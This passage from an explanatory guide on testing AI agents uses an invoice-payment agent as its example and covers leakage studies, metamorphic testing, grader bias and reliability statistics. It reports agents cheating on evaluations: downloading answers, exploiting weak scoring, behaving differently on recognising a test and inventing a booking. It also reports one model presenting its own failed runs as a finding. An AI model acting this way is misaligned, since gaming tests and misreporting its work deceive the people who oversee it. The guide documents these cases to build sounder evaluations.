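This was a rough measurement. The team doesn't describe any pass criteria set in advance, and three of the five failed attempts to modify existing projects involved the same programming tool, nbdev. A company that doesn't use nbdev should probably discount those three failures, but they were relevant to Answer.AI, which does use it. Cognition later reported that Devin had become much better at understanding large codebases and that the merge rate for its proposed code changes had doubled.

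The other case had a more formal design. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, had released the AI Scientist, an agent meant to carry out research from the idea to the finished paper. Sakana had published the code and a preprint, but Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) knew of no thorough independent assessment based on running the agent. For *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, they gave it a working experiment on film recommendations and two starting ideas, and it added ten more.

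Five of the twelve experiments failed because of coding errors. The other seven produced papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. In one experiment, the agent was supposed to try four values of a setting but used only the first. It also failed to rerun the method it was comparing against, so the new method appeared more accurate, although its design makes that impossible. A test that checked only whether the code ran and the agent produced a paper would have passed this experiment.

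The evaluation cost $42 in model fees and took about 25 hours of human work after installation. Beel and colleagues acknowledge that they used one dataset, one research field and one template. The AI Scientist's built-in reviewer flagged the papers' reliance on a single small dataset, but this apparent fault came from the test set-up, because the testers had supplied only that dataset. By April 2025 Sakana had built a successor to the system, which it described in *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025).

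### The same scenarios in two environments

A second test set-up can help to expose faults caused by the first. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (June 2026), the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea reported testing agents in two set-ups. Baek, Noh and colleagues wrote 12 office and customer-service scenarios in which nobody attacks the agent but it handles data that it shouldn't pass on. Both institutes used these scenarios, the same marking criteria and the same three unnamed agent models. Each built its own environment and ran every scenario ten times with each model, for 720 runs in all. Singapore used simulated or local services, while Korea connected some scenarios to live ones, including a workspace on the messaging service Slack.

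On the six scenarios that Korea designed, the models met these shares of the criteria:

| Model | Correctness, Singapore's environment | Correctness, Korea's environment | Safety, Singapore's environment | Safety, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 83.8% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% | 92.7% | 91.2% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% | 84.6% | 80.2% |

Model B handled data most safely in both environments, and also on Singapore's six scenarios. The institutes disagreed about which model did the work best, with B ahead in Singapore and A ahead in Korea. Part of the gap arises because Singapore left out 17 runs that didn't finish within its limit, while Korea had no such runs. Counting those runs as complete failures lowers Singapore's correctness figures to 81.3%, 86.5% and 79.0%, but doesn't change which model leads in either country.

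Both environments also showed that an agent can leak data while completing a task. In one scenario, a pushy customer asks about a late laptop and demands the supplier's name and prices. Models A and C met every correctness criterion in Singapore's environment, but none of their runs was fully safe. In Korea's environment, they met 93% and 98% of the correctness criteria, and at most a fifth of their runs were fully safe.

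The share of runs that were both fully correct and fully safe was less stable. For model B on Singapore's scenarios, it was 58.3% in one environment and 35.0% in the other. An invoice buyer who gets such a figure from only one environment should expect it to vary by more than the sampling error for that number of runs.

Some safety criteria couldn't be tested because the agent never took the relevant action. For example, an agent that sends no email can't leak anything in one. The institutes marked such criteria "not applicable" and left them out of the safety score. They made up at most 3% of safety criteria for any model in Singapore's environment but up to 19.1% in Korea's. The assessor should likewise report how often the invoice agent got far enough to make a payment.

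The environments weren't fully independent, because the same language model played the user and marked the results in both, so its mistakes could appear in both. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user began to behave like an assistant and offered to do the agent's job. In one flight booking, the agent reported that it couldn't find the reservation, and the simulated user made up a confirmation number, flight times and a price. Baek and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the simulated user more facts about the scenario and telling it to keep to them. In the invoice tests, a model might play the manager who approves payments, and it would ruin a test of requirement 3 if it claimed to have already approved something.

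### Good scores for the wrong reason

An agent can also pass a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman call this cheating even if the agent broke no stated rule, because the score is still misleading. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where they work, searched its old test logs for examples.

Some agents found the answers to their tests. On a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI caught GPT-5 downloading a published walkthrough and submitting the secret string it contained. On another puzzle, CAISI had left the answer in a configuration file that agents could read. Scale AI, another evaluator, found that blocking access to Hugging Face, which hosted many of the benchmarks, lowered models' scores by about 15%, according to CAISI's *AI models can cheat on evaluations?*.

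The invoice tests could easily repeat this mistake. If the assessor copies last year's mailbox and ledger as they stand today, the agent can look up how a clerk paid each test invoice. The copy has to match the records as they were the day before the invoice arrived, without the later ledger entries or the supplier's thank-you email.

Other agents exploited the scoring. One of CAISI's tasks required the agent to crash a server through a particular software flaw, but the scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o flooded the server with random data instead. At least 4.8% of the logs from that benchmark contained a success that exploited the scoring, compared with about 0.3% on each of two others. CAISI was using a non-public version of the benchmark with some private tasks, so keeping tasks private doesn't fix a weak scoring rule. For the invoice agent,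 the scoring script should read the fake bank's records rather than the ledger, because the agent writes the ledger.

A score can also be too low because the testers failed to bring out what the agent can do (weak elicitation). They may have allowed too few steps, left out a tool or described the task badly. Restrictions against cheating can have the same effect. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends weighing legitimate uses of the internet against the risk of cheating, and CAISI now runs its programming tests offline but allows access to selected sites in its hacking tests.

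CAISI also rewrote its instructions to agents. One old rule limited agents to the information provided, although CAISI thought it was reasonable to download the target's source code. An agent that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage against one that didn't. The new rule allows agents to use the source code but not to look up analyses of the flaw. Under another rule, crashing the server by other means counts as a failure.

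Someone buying an agent to handle invoices should be more careful than CAISI about adding rules to the test. CAISI compares what models can do, so it helps if they all understand the task in the same way. The buyer wants to know what this agent will do in the accounts department, where nobody will remind it not to mark unpaid invoices as paid. Any rule added for the test has to stay in the deployed agent, or the results will not apply to the agent in use.

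### Agents that recognise a test

Some agents behave differently when they conclude that a situation is a test. Baek and colleagues found explicit signs of this only in the flight-booking scenario. After a card error, one agent remarked that the site looked like a demonstration and searched for a test payment button. When the external booking site wouldn't open, another made up a reservation and added the flights to the calendar, reasoning that this was a test environment.

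Those agents wrote down what they suspected, but others may suspect it without writing it down, so searching the traces gives only a minimum count. It is better to remove the clues that reveal the test. Baek and colleagues disguised local web addresses and file paths, changed timestamps to fit the story and left irrelevant files in place. A fake mailbox likewise needs newsletters, old conversations and invoices for uneven amounts such as €1,183.47 as well as round ones such as €1,000. It should not include a supplier with a name like Test Ltd.

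The assessor can measure how much the remaining clues matter by running the same invoices in two versions of the test. Suppose the agent waits for the manager's approval in 49 of 50 runs when the mailbox address contains the word "sandbox", but in only 41 of 50 when it looks like an ordinary company address (invented figures). A gap at least that large would appear by chance only about 16 times in 1,000. The "sandbox" version would then have made the agent look more careful than it is. The assessor can test the wording of a task in the same way, for example by adding or removing a sentence saying that payments must follow company policy. If a small change in wording changes the score a lot, the assessor should report the results for each wording and give most weight to the one closest to the buyer's real emails.

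### Checks before the first scored run

- **Solve each task by hand.** An accountant completes it in the test environment with the agent's tools and permissions. If she can't, and the task isn't meant to be impossible, the environment is at fault.
- **Run a program that does nothing.** It should fail every task that requires a payment or a question to a person.
- **Run a program that pays every invoice at once.** If it passes the tasks on approval or duplicates, the scoring is broken.
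- **Search for the answers.** Look through the mailbox, ledger, files and memory for anything dated after the invoice arrived, and for the expected results themselves.
- **Try to get out.** From the test machine, attempt to reach the real bank, the real mailbox and an ordinary website. All three attempts should fail.
- **Force each fault once.** Confirm that the fake bank really times out, refuses payments and loses confirmations when told to.
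- **Reset twice and compare.** The files, balances and clock should be the same both times.
- **Read ten trial runs in full.** Look for missing tools, step limits that cut the agent off, simulated people who make things up, and remarks about tests or demonstrations. Then discard these runs, fix what they revealed and freeze the environment along with the agent.

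## Judge the results when no correct answer is known

Even in a sound test environment, someone has to decide whether each run went right. An accountant can work out the correct payment for 200 invoices. If the assessor then makes 2,000 variations, the accountant needs about 167 hours to work through them at five minutes each (invented figures). For some invoices, such as a bill for a partly damaged delivery, two accountants may disagree. Testers call this the oracle problem, the difficulty of finding a reliable way to judge whether a result is correct.

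There are several partial ways round it, ranked here by how well the assessor could defend a verdict that the vendor disputes:

| Method | What the assessor needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Records from the bank, ledger and mailbox | Anything the script doesn't compare |
| Check of one requirement | A requirement precise enough to check | Errors that no requirement covers |
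| Metamorphic relation | Two tasks that differ in a known way | Errors that affect both runs alike |
| Comparison of two systems | A second system that does the same job | Errors that both systems make |
| Expert grading | A qualified person's time | Details the expert overlooks |
| Model grading | Another model, and human labels to check it against | False reports that sound convincing |

The order is only approximate. Mughal and Bilal (2026) reviewed 83 studies in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* and similarly ranked oracles by what a tester could cite to defend a verdict. They note that a faulty specification can be a worse guide than a well-tested second program.

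### Checks that need no complete answer

A script can find some faults without knowing the correct payment. If €1,840 left the bank but the agent entered €1,480 in the ledger, there is an error regardless of the invoice amount. A payment of any size to an unlisted account breaks requirement 2. But if the agent pays the wrong amount to a listed account and enters that same amount in the ledger, neither check will catch it. The script can find that error only if it has a reliable figure to compare the payment with.

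Scripts can also grade badly. Scale AI found that all-or-nothing grading was one of two main weaknesses in the scripts for OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks with many steps. If the invoice agent received only a single pass or fail, a missing ledger entry would count the same as a payment to a thief, so the assessor should record a separate result for each requirement.

### How metamorphic testing works

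T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998. The tester changes an input in a known way and checks whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) uses squaring as an example. If x₁ = −x₂, then x₁² = x₂². A program that returns different squares for 12,345 and −12,345 therefore has a fault, and the tester can find it without calculating 12,345².

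The original task is called the source task, and the changed version is called the follow-up task. The metamorphic relation is the rule that connects their results. Once someone has written a relation, a program can apply it to thousands of tasks.

### Four relations for the invoice agent

Suppose a supplier bills the buyer for 10 boxes of paper at €12.50 each and €30 for delivery, plus 20% VAT (all the figures in this example are invented). The assessor could test four relations:

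| Follow-up task | Relation | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Put the delivery line above the paper line | The payment stays the same | The agent pays €186, then €150 |
| Reword the request from "pay this invoice" to "please settle the attached bill" | The payee stays the same | The agent pays the supplier, then the delivery firm |
| Send a second copy of the invoice after the first run | The agent makes no further payment | The agent pays another €186 |
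| Double the quantity to 20 boxes | The payment rises by €150 | The payment rises by €186 |

In the first violation, the order of the lines doesn't affect what the buyer owes, so the correct payment, c, is the same for both tasks. The agent's payments were €186 and €150, which can't both equal c, so at least one was wrong. The assessor has proved a fault without knowing c, but hasn't shown which run contains it.

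The proof holds only if the relation is true, both runs started from the same saved state, and the script read the payments correctly. It also doesn't show that the new order caused the error, because the agent's output varies even between runs of the same task. Repeating the source task unchanged several times would help check this. If those payments differ too, the order of the lines may not have caused the error.

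In the fourth relation, the payment rises by €150, the price of 10 more boxes with VAT (10 × €12.50 × 1.2). It doesn't double, because the delivery charge stays the same. The tester also has to double the quantity on the purchase order and add €150 to the printed total. Otherwise the documents won't match, and the agent should hold the invoice. The relation would also fail if the supplier gave bulk discounts. A task contract, described earlier, can catch changes like these before the agent runs.

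The duplicate test is an exception to the usual reset between runs, because the first payment must still be in the ledger and the agent's memory when the second copy arrives.

An agent can satisfy all four relations and still be wrong. Suppose it leaves the delivery charge out of every payment. It pays €150 for the source task, regardless of how the tester orders the lines or words the request. It pays nothing for the second copy and €300 for 20 boxes, a rise of exactly €150. Yet both payments are €36 too low.

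A fifth relation would expose this fault by requiring that adding €10 to the delivery charge adds €12 to the payment. But no set of relations covers every consistent mistake, such as always using a supplier's old bank account. An agent that never pays anyone also satisfies the first three relations. The assessor therefore still needs some invoices for which an accountant has worked out the full answer.

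### False alarms when the results are text

Terragni's group collected 191 relations for language tasks from a review of 1,024 papers. They implemented 36 and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. On average, the models violated the relation being tested in 18% of tests. The group checked 937 violations by hand and found that only about 62% were real faults.

False alarms can happen when a paraphrase changes the meaning or when two differently worded answers are both acceptable. The software that compares the answers can also be wrong. The invoice assessor avoids most of these comparison problems by comparing payments, but a careless rewording of the request can still change what the agent should do.

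### ReliabilityBench compares end states

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) applies metamorphic testing to agents and judges them by the end state instead of their wording. For example, a script checks whether the right passenger has a confirmed flight, regardless of how the agent booked it.

The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Light changes to a task substitute synonyms, change date formats or reorder conditions. Medium changes add irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections partway through. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o in two harness designs, with and without simulated faults in the tools, and ran each combination twice. This gave 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs compared types of fault.

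Gemini succeeded in 96.9% of 160 runs on the original tasks and 88.1% of 160 runs on those with medium changes, so its failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. Both agents did worse when the wording changed, but the models are old, and 20 simple tasks are too few to predict how often another agent will fail.

Gupta already knew the goal of each task, so the benchmark avoids the hardest part of the oracle problem. The benchmark's formal relation requires only that both runs get the same verdict, so an agent could satisfy it by failing both. An assessor who doesn't know the answer can compare the two payments directly.

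The simulated timeouts are also too easy a test for a payment agent. When timeouts were the only fault, the agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs. But according to the paper's pseudocode, the test program returned an error without carrying out the action, so retrying couldn't duplicate it. A payment agent could pay twice if it retried after the bank had made the payment but the confirmation was lost.

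### A stable answer may still be wrong

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, tested seven models on 19 science and economics problems. Despite the title, the models used no tools. The researchers applied eight relations: they left the problem unchanged, paraphrased it, reordered its facts, expanded it, shortened it, gave it an academic setting, gave it a business setting, or added a contrast with another scenario.

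Each answer's score was its embedding similarity to a reference solution, and a response counted as stable if rewording the problem moved the score by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B, one of the smaller models, had the highest share of stable responses, at 79.6%. Hermes-4-70B had the highest average score, but only 50.7% of its responses were stable. A buyer therefore can't assume that the model with the best score will also be the most stable when the wording changes.

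The paper also argues that larger models in the same family were less robust, but its results are mixed, so size seems to be a poor guide to robustness. The larger gpt-oss model was stable in 64.5% of cases and the smaller one in 27.0%.

Some models had particular weaknesses. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored noticeably lower when the researchers reordered the facts, which is the same kind of change as reordering the lines of an invoice. All seven models scored lower when the problem included a contrast. But de Zarzà and colleagues acknowledge that adding a contrast doesn't strictly preserve the problem's meaning, so a changed answer doesn't prove a fault in the model.

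Each model answered each version only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to copy the method, because an embedding may treat "pay €186" and "pay €168" as the same answer when their text is nearly identical. A model's answers can also be stable because it makes the same mistake every time.

### Compare two independent systems

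The assessor can use differential testing, which means giving the same invoices to a second system, such as the buyer's old invoice-scanning program, and looking for disagreements. If the two systems propose different payments for an invoice, at least one is wrong. An accountant then has to read perhaps 60 disputed invoices instead of all 2,000 (invented figures).

Agreement is convincing only if the systems make different mistakes. Suppose one is wrong on 2% of invoices and the other on 3%. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.06% of invoices, or 6 in 10,000. If both tend to misread the same faint digits, they could both be wrong on as many as 2%. Mughal and Bilal consider a separately developed program the strongest comparison, and several programs written by the same language model the weakest. Two agents that use the same model may also share many errors.

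### Expert grading and Epoch AI's own work

An expert can judge things that are hard to put into a script, such as whether the agent asked the manager a sensible question. The assessor should write the marking scheme before anyone sees the results, and hide from the markers whether an agent or a clerk did the work. Having two accountants mark some of the same runs shows how much the verdict depends on who gives it.

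In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, graded six models this way on 11 tasks from its own work, including graphic design, data tools and research planning. Each model got about the same context a new employee would get, its own workspace and one attempt without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the items on which Epoch AI would judge an employee. It still counts this as a failure because Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back if a person had submitted it. Similarly, an invoice agent that gets the supplier, amount and date right meets three items out of four, but it still loses the money if it gets the bank account wrong.

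The grader needs to understand the work being judged. For example, GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment on other models but set their output limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who checked only whether the report contained a clear finding might have given it credit.

In November, Epoch AI reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. A buyer therefore can't assume that a model with top benchmark scores will do the buyer's work well enough.

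Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task that Claude Fable 5.1 usually did acceptably, so the finding of "none" applies to the work that models still couldn't do, not to everything Epoch AI's staff do.

### Errors of model graders

A language model can grade thousands of runs cheaply, but its grades may have little basis. Mughal and Bilal point out that "LLM as a judge" describes how someone reached a verdict, not why anyone should trust it. An assessor who gives the model requirement 6, the invoice and the purchase order lets anyone who disputes the verdict check it against those documents. If the assessor only asks whether the payment looks right, the verdict depends on whatever the model learned in training. Just over half of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review used no specification.

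Models may also favour their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* calls this self-preference: relative to human judgments, a model scores its own output higher than output from people or other models. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, self-preference changed with that ability, which suggests that recognition is part of the cause.

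A more capable grader may still favor its own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability didn't reduce this self-preference and could make it worse.

The agent may also learn to pursue what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at this. Although this is a commentator's impression and not a measurement, it is still a good reason to give the invoice grader the bank's records and leave out the agent's own account of its success.

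### Measure the grader against human labels

Before relying on a model grader, the assessor has accountants label a random sample of runs without seeing the model's verdicts. Suppose they label 200 runs, with these results (the figures in this section are invented):

| | Model flags the run | Model passes the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountants find a fault | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Accountants find no fault | 9 | 171 | 180 |

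The model's verdicts matched the accountants' on 185 of the 200 runs, or 92.5%. A grader that passed every run would have matched on 90%, so it is more useful to look at the faulty and good runs separately. The model caught 14 of the 20 faulty runs (70%) and wrongly flagged 9 of the 180 good ones (5%).

The assessor can use these two rates to correct a later count. Suppose the model flags 200 of 2,000 new runs, or 10%. If p is the true share of faulty runs, then 0.10 = 0.70p + 0.05(1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.077, so about 154 runs are probably faulty. The correction assumes that the model makes errors at the same rates on the new runs, so the assessor should label a fresh sample if the invoices change.

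Twenty faulty runs are too few to measure the 70% precisely. The assessor can create more by altering the records of good runs, for example by changing the bank account or adding a second payment. These altered runs need their own score, because planted faults may be easier to spot than the agent's real mistakes. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often judge an oracle by its resemblance to a known one than by whether it catches planted faults.

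To measure self-preference, the assessor compares the grader's scores with human scores for work by different agents, since a higher score alone could mean that the work is better. Suppose the grader gives work by its own model an average of 4.3 out of 5, while accountants give it 3.8, and both give another model's work 3.9. The grader overrates its own model's work by half a point.

Testers can also use metamorphic relations to check the grader. If the grader chooses between two explanations for holding an invoice, swapping their order must not change its choice. Its verdict on a payment should also stay the same when the tester adds "I have checked this carefully" to the agent's last message.

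## Run the tests often enough and state what the results prove

An agent's results vary from run to run, so an assessor who runs a task once and sees the agent succeed can't tell whether it always succeeds on that task or was lucky.

Suppose the agent handles one particular invoice correctly in 90% of runs (an invented figure), and the result of one run doesn't affect the next. Over eight runs, the chance of at least one success, which testers call pass@8, is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost 100%. The chance that all eight runs succeed, called pass^8, is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

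Pass@k is useful when a person will choose the best of k attempts, as a programmer might with eight drafts of a function. The buyer of a payment agent should care about pass^k, because a correct payment on the second attempt doesn't recover money that the first attempt sent wrongly.

An average success rate can also hide how failures are spread. Suppose two agents each process the same ten invoices many times and succeed in 90% of runs. The first always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong, while the second has a 10% chance of failing on any invoice in any run. With one run per invoice, both would score about nine out of ten. Over eight runs, the first would get nine invoices right every time, and the second only about four. If the tenth invoice is the only one in a foreign currency, the buyer can send such invoices to a clerk, but random failures have no such easy remedy.

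### Twelve measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides reliability into four dimensions drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how similarly the agent behaves in repeated runs. Robustness is how well it copes with faults and changes in wording or format. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Safety, which the paper defines narrowly, is how often the agent breaks set rules and how serious the consequences are. Twelve scores from 0 to 1 measure these dimensions, and higher is better.

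| Dimension | Score | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks, where p̂ is the share of successful runs on a task |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between two runs' action frequencies |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps to edit to turn one run's sequence into another's |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of cost, time and so on, divided by the mean |
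| Robustness | Faults | Success rate with tool faults ÷ normal success rate, capped at 1 |
| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with changed data formats and tool interfaces |
| Robustness | Prompt | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Probability that a success has a higher stated confidence than a failure (AUROC) |
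| Predictability | Brier | 1 − average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for success and 0 for failure |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity of the tasks with a broken rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

Two of the invoice agent's runs from the state diagram show how the action scores differ. "Read, match, pay, record" and "read, pay, match, record" contain the same actions, so the mix score is 1. Turning one four-step sequence into the other takes two edits, so the order score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Princeton's *Methodology* compares only successful runs this way, since failed runs can differ for unrelated reasons.

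For outcome consistency, a task with five successes or five failures in five runs scores 1. Four successes give a score of (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so the score means little without the success rate. Five runs also tend to give too high a score. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but over five runs it would average 0.2.

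An earlier version of this formula gave 0 to every task with mixed results, so four successes out of five scored the same as an even split. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* credits four outside readers with spotting the mistake. Anyone with the raw counts could recalculate the scores, which is a good reason to publish the counts.

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose the invoice agent assigns 90% confidence to every payment, and 90% of its payments are correct. It is perfectly calibrated, but the accounts team can't use its confidence scores to find the wrong payments. Its discrimination score would be 0.5, the same as guessing.

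The overall reliability score is the average of the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does great damage in the other 1%.

### Reliability has risen less than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released over about two years. They used the 165 tasks in a public part of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that search the web and work with files, and 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ2-bench. They excluded the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output where they could, but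 results still varied between runs.

They then repeated the tasks, rewording each instruction five ways, changing the format of the tools, and making tools fail with a probability of 0.2. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. They used a language model to check whether the agent had broken any rules.

Accuracy rose steadily across model releases, but overall reliability improved only slightly. This improvement was moderate on τ-bench and close to zero on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved noticeably, but outcome consistency stayed low. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but some did much worse when the researchers only reworded the task.

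The newest models on Princeton's tracker in late November 2026 were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All four were much more accurate than earlier models, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. This pattern may not hold for models released since then. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranged from 16.7% to 80.0%, and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87.

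These two ranges are not directly comparable. Robustness makes up a third of the reliability score, and its lowest score was already 0.84, which left little room to improve. The individual scores are more useful to a buyer. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54 for discrimination, so asking it which of its answers were wrong would have been little better than guessing. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it failed so regularly.

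The most common violation on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, although the newest models broke rules much less often. That finding is a reason to test closely the amounts a payment agent charges and refunds, but it is not an estimate of how often the agent will get them wrong. The study used two benchmarks with one harness each, and a different harness could produce different results.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

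A success rate from a sample is only an estimate of the agent's true rate, and a confidence interval gives a range around that estimate. If an assessor repeated the whole test many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses these intervals to reach one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required success rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the required rate lies inside the interval, the test is inconclusive.

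Suppose the invoice agent handles 45 of 50 invoices correctly and the buyer requires a rate of 0.85 (invented figures). AgentAssay uses the Wilson interval, which works well for small samples. With an observed rate p̂, n runs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its lower end is:

[p̂ + z²/2n − z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For p̂ = 0.9 and n = 50, this is (0.9 + 0.0384 − 0.0916) / 1.0768, or 0.786. (Bhardwaj prints 0.789 for the same example, which doesn't match the formula.) The observed rate is above 0.85, but 0.786 is below it, so the test hasn't shown that the agent meets the requirement.

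| Successes | 95% interval | Verdict for a required rate of 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 35 of 50 | 0.562 to 0.809 | Fail |
| 45 of 50 | 0.786 to 0.957 | Inconclusive |
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | Inconclusive |
| 180 of 200 | 0.851 to 0.934 | Pass |

The assessor should set the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the interval after every run and stops as soon as the agent passes will approve too many bad agents, because a lucky streak is enough for a bad agent to pass.

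A sequential test lets the assessor stop early without this problem. Suppose the assessor wants to distinguish an agent that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 80% of the time, and accepts a 5% chance of failing the better agent and a 10% chance of passing the worse one. The assessor keeps a score that starts at 0. Each failed run adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.693, and each successful run subtracts ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.118. The agent fails the test if the score reaches 2.89 and passes if it falls to −2.25, so an agent that makes no mistakes passes after 20 runs.

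Bhardwaj's formulas give an average of about 54 runs for either agent, although the paper's example lists 52 and 34. A comparable test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100. Sequential testing reduced the number of runs by 78% in Bhardwaj's experiments, which covered five models and 7,605 runs and cost $227. The reduction may be smaller for other agents, because the test needs the most runs when an agent's true rate lies between the two rates being compared.

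Comparing two versions of an agent takes more runs than checking one version against a fixed success rate, because both results are uncertain. By Bhardwaj's formula, the assessor needs about 215 runs of each version to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%.

### Accuracy on the tested tasks and on similar ones

With 1,000 runs, an assessor can test an agent once on each of 1,000 invoices or 20 times on each of 50, and the results support different claims. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report NIST published as AI 800-3, defines an agent's benchmark accuracy as its accuracy on the exact tasks in a test, and its generalized accuracy as the accuracy it would have on all similar tasks.

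Suppose the agent gets 40 of the 50 repeated invoices right every time and the other ten wrong every time (invented figures). Its benchmark accuracy is 80%, with very little doubt. But the buyer wants to know how accurate the agent will be on next year's invoices, and the assessor has only 50 examples from which to estimate that. With 40 successes in 50, the 95% Wilson interval is 67% to 89%. Treating the 1,000 runs as 1,000 separate invoices would shrink the interval to between 77% and 82% and greatly overstate the test's precision.

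This also affects comparisons between agents. NIST's *New Report* summarises tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks and notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on the wider population of similar questions. The invoice buyer could pick the agent that scored higher on last year's sample and find that it does no better than the other on next year's.

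Keller and colleagues recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each question's difficulty and each system's ability. These often give narrower intervals but require more assumptions. They also separate inconsistency on the same question from differences between questions. For example, the systems averaged about 83% on two sets of questions in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning benchmark, one about simple tables and the other about whether arguments were logically valid. Their results were more consistent on each table question than on each validity question, but varied more from one table question to another.

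When results vary mostly between tasks, as with the 50 invoices above, new tasks improve the estimate more than repeated runs do. An assessor with 1,000 runs could run the agent once on each of 800 invoices to estimate its overall success rate, then ten times on each of another 20 to measure its consistency.

### What a clean record proves

How high a failure rate a clean record leaves possible depends on the number of runs.

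If the agent fails with probability p on each run, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the upper bound at 95% confidence, the assessor looks for the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

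| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Approximation 3/n | Wrong payments per 10,000 invoices at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 1,391 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% | 582 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 100 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10 |

After 299 clean runs, the buyer still can't rule out 100 wrong payments in the next 10,000 invoices. If the average wrong payment were €600 (an invented figure), the buyer would have €60,000 to recover. The true error rate may be much lower, since 1% is only an upper bound, but the buyer can't establish that from these runs alone.

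The bound means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, a record this clean would occur at most about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

If one run fails, the assessor can't discard the batch and start again, but should count the failure and add more runs. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing a batch of 299 runs without a failure. Over five batches, it has about a 22% chance of completing at least one without a failure. With one failure, it takes about 473 runs in total to show that the rate is no higher than 1%.

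The same arithmetic applies to safety tests of models. Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight widely used sets of test questions. If a model's failure rate is 0.1%, the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT would reveal no failures about 73% of the time, since 0.999³¹³ ≈ 0.73. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, would reveal none 59% of the time, and even the largest set, with 2,100 questions, would reveal none 12% of the time.

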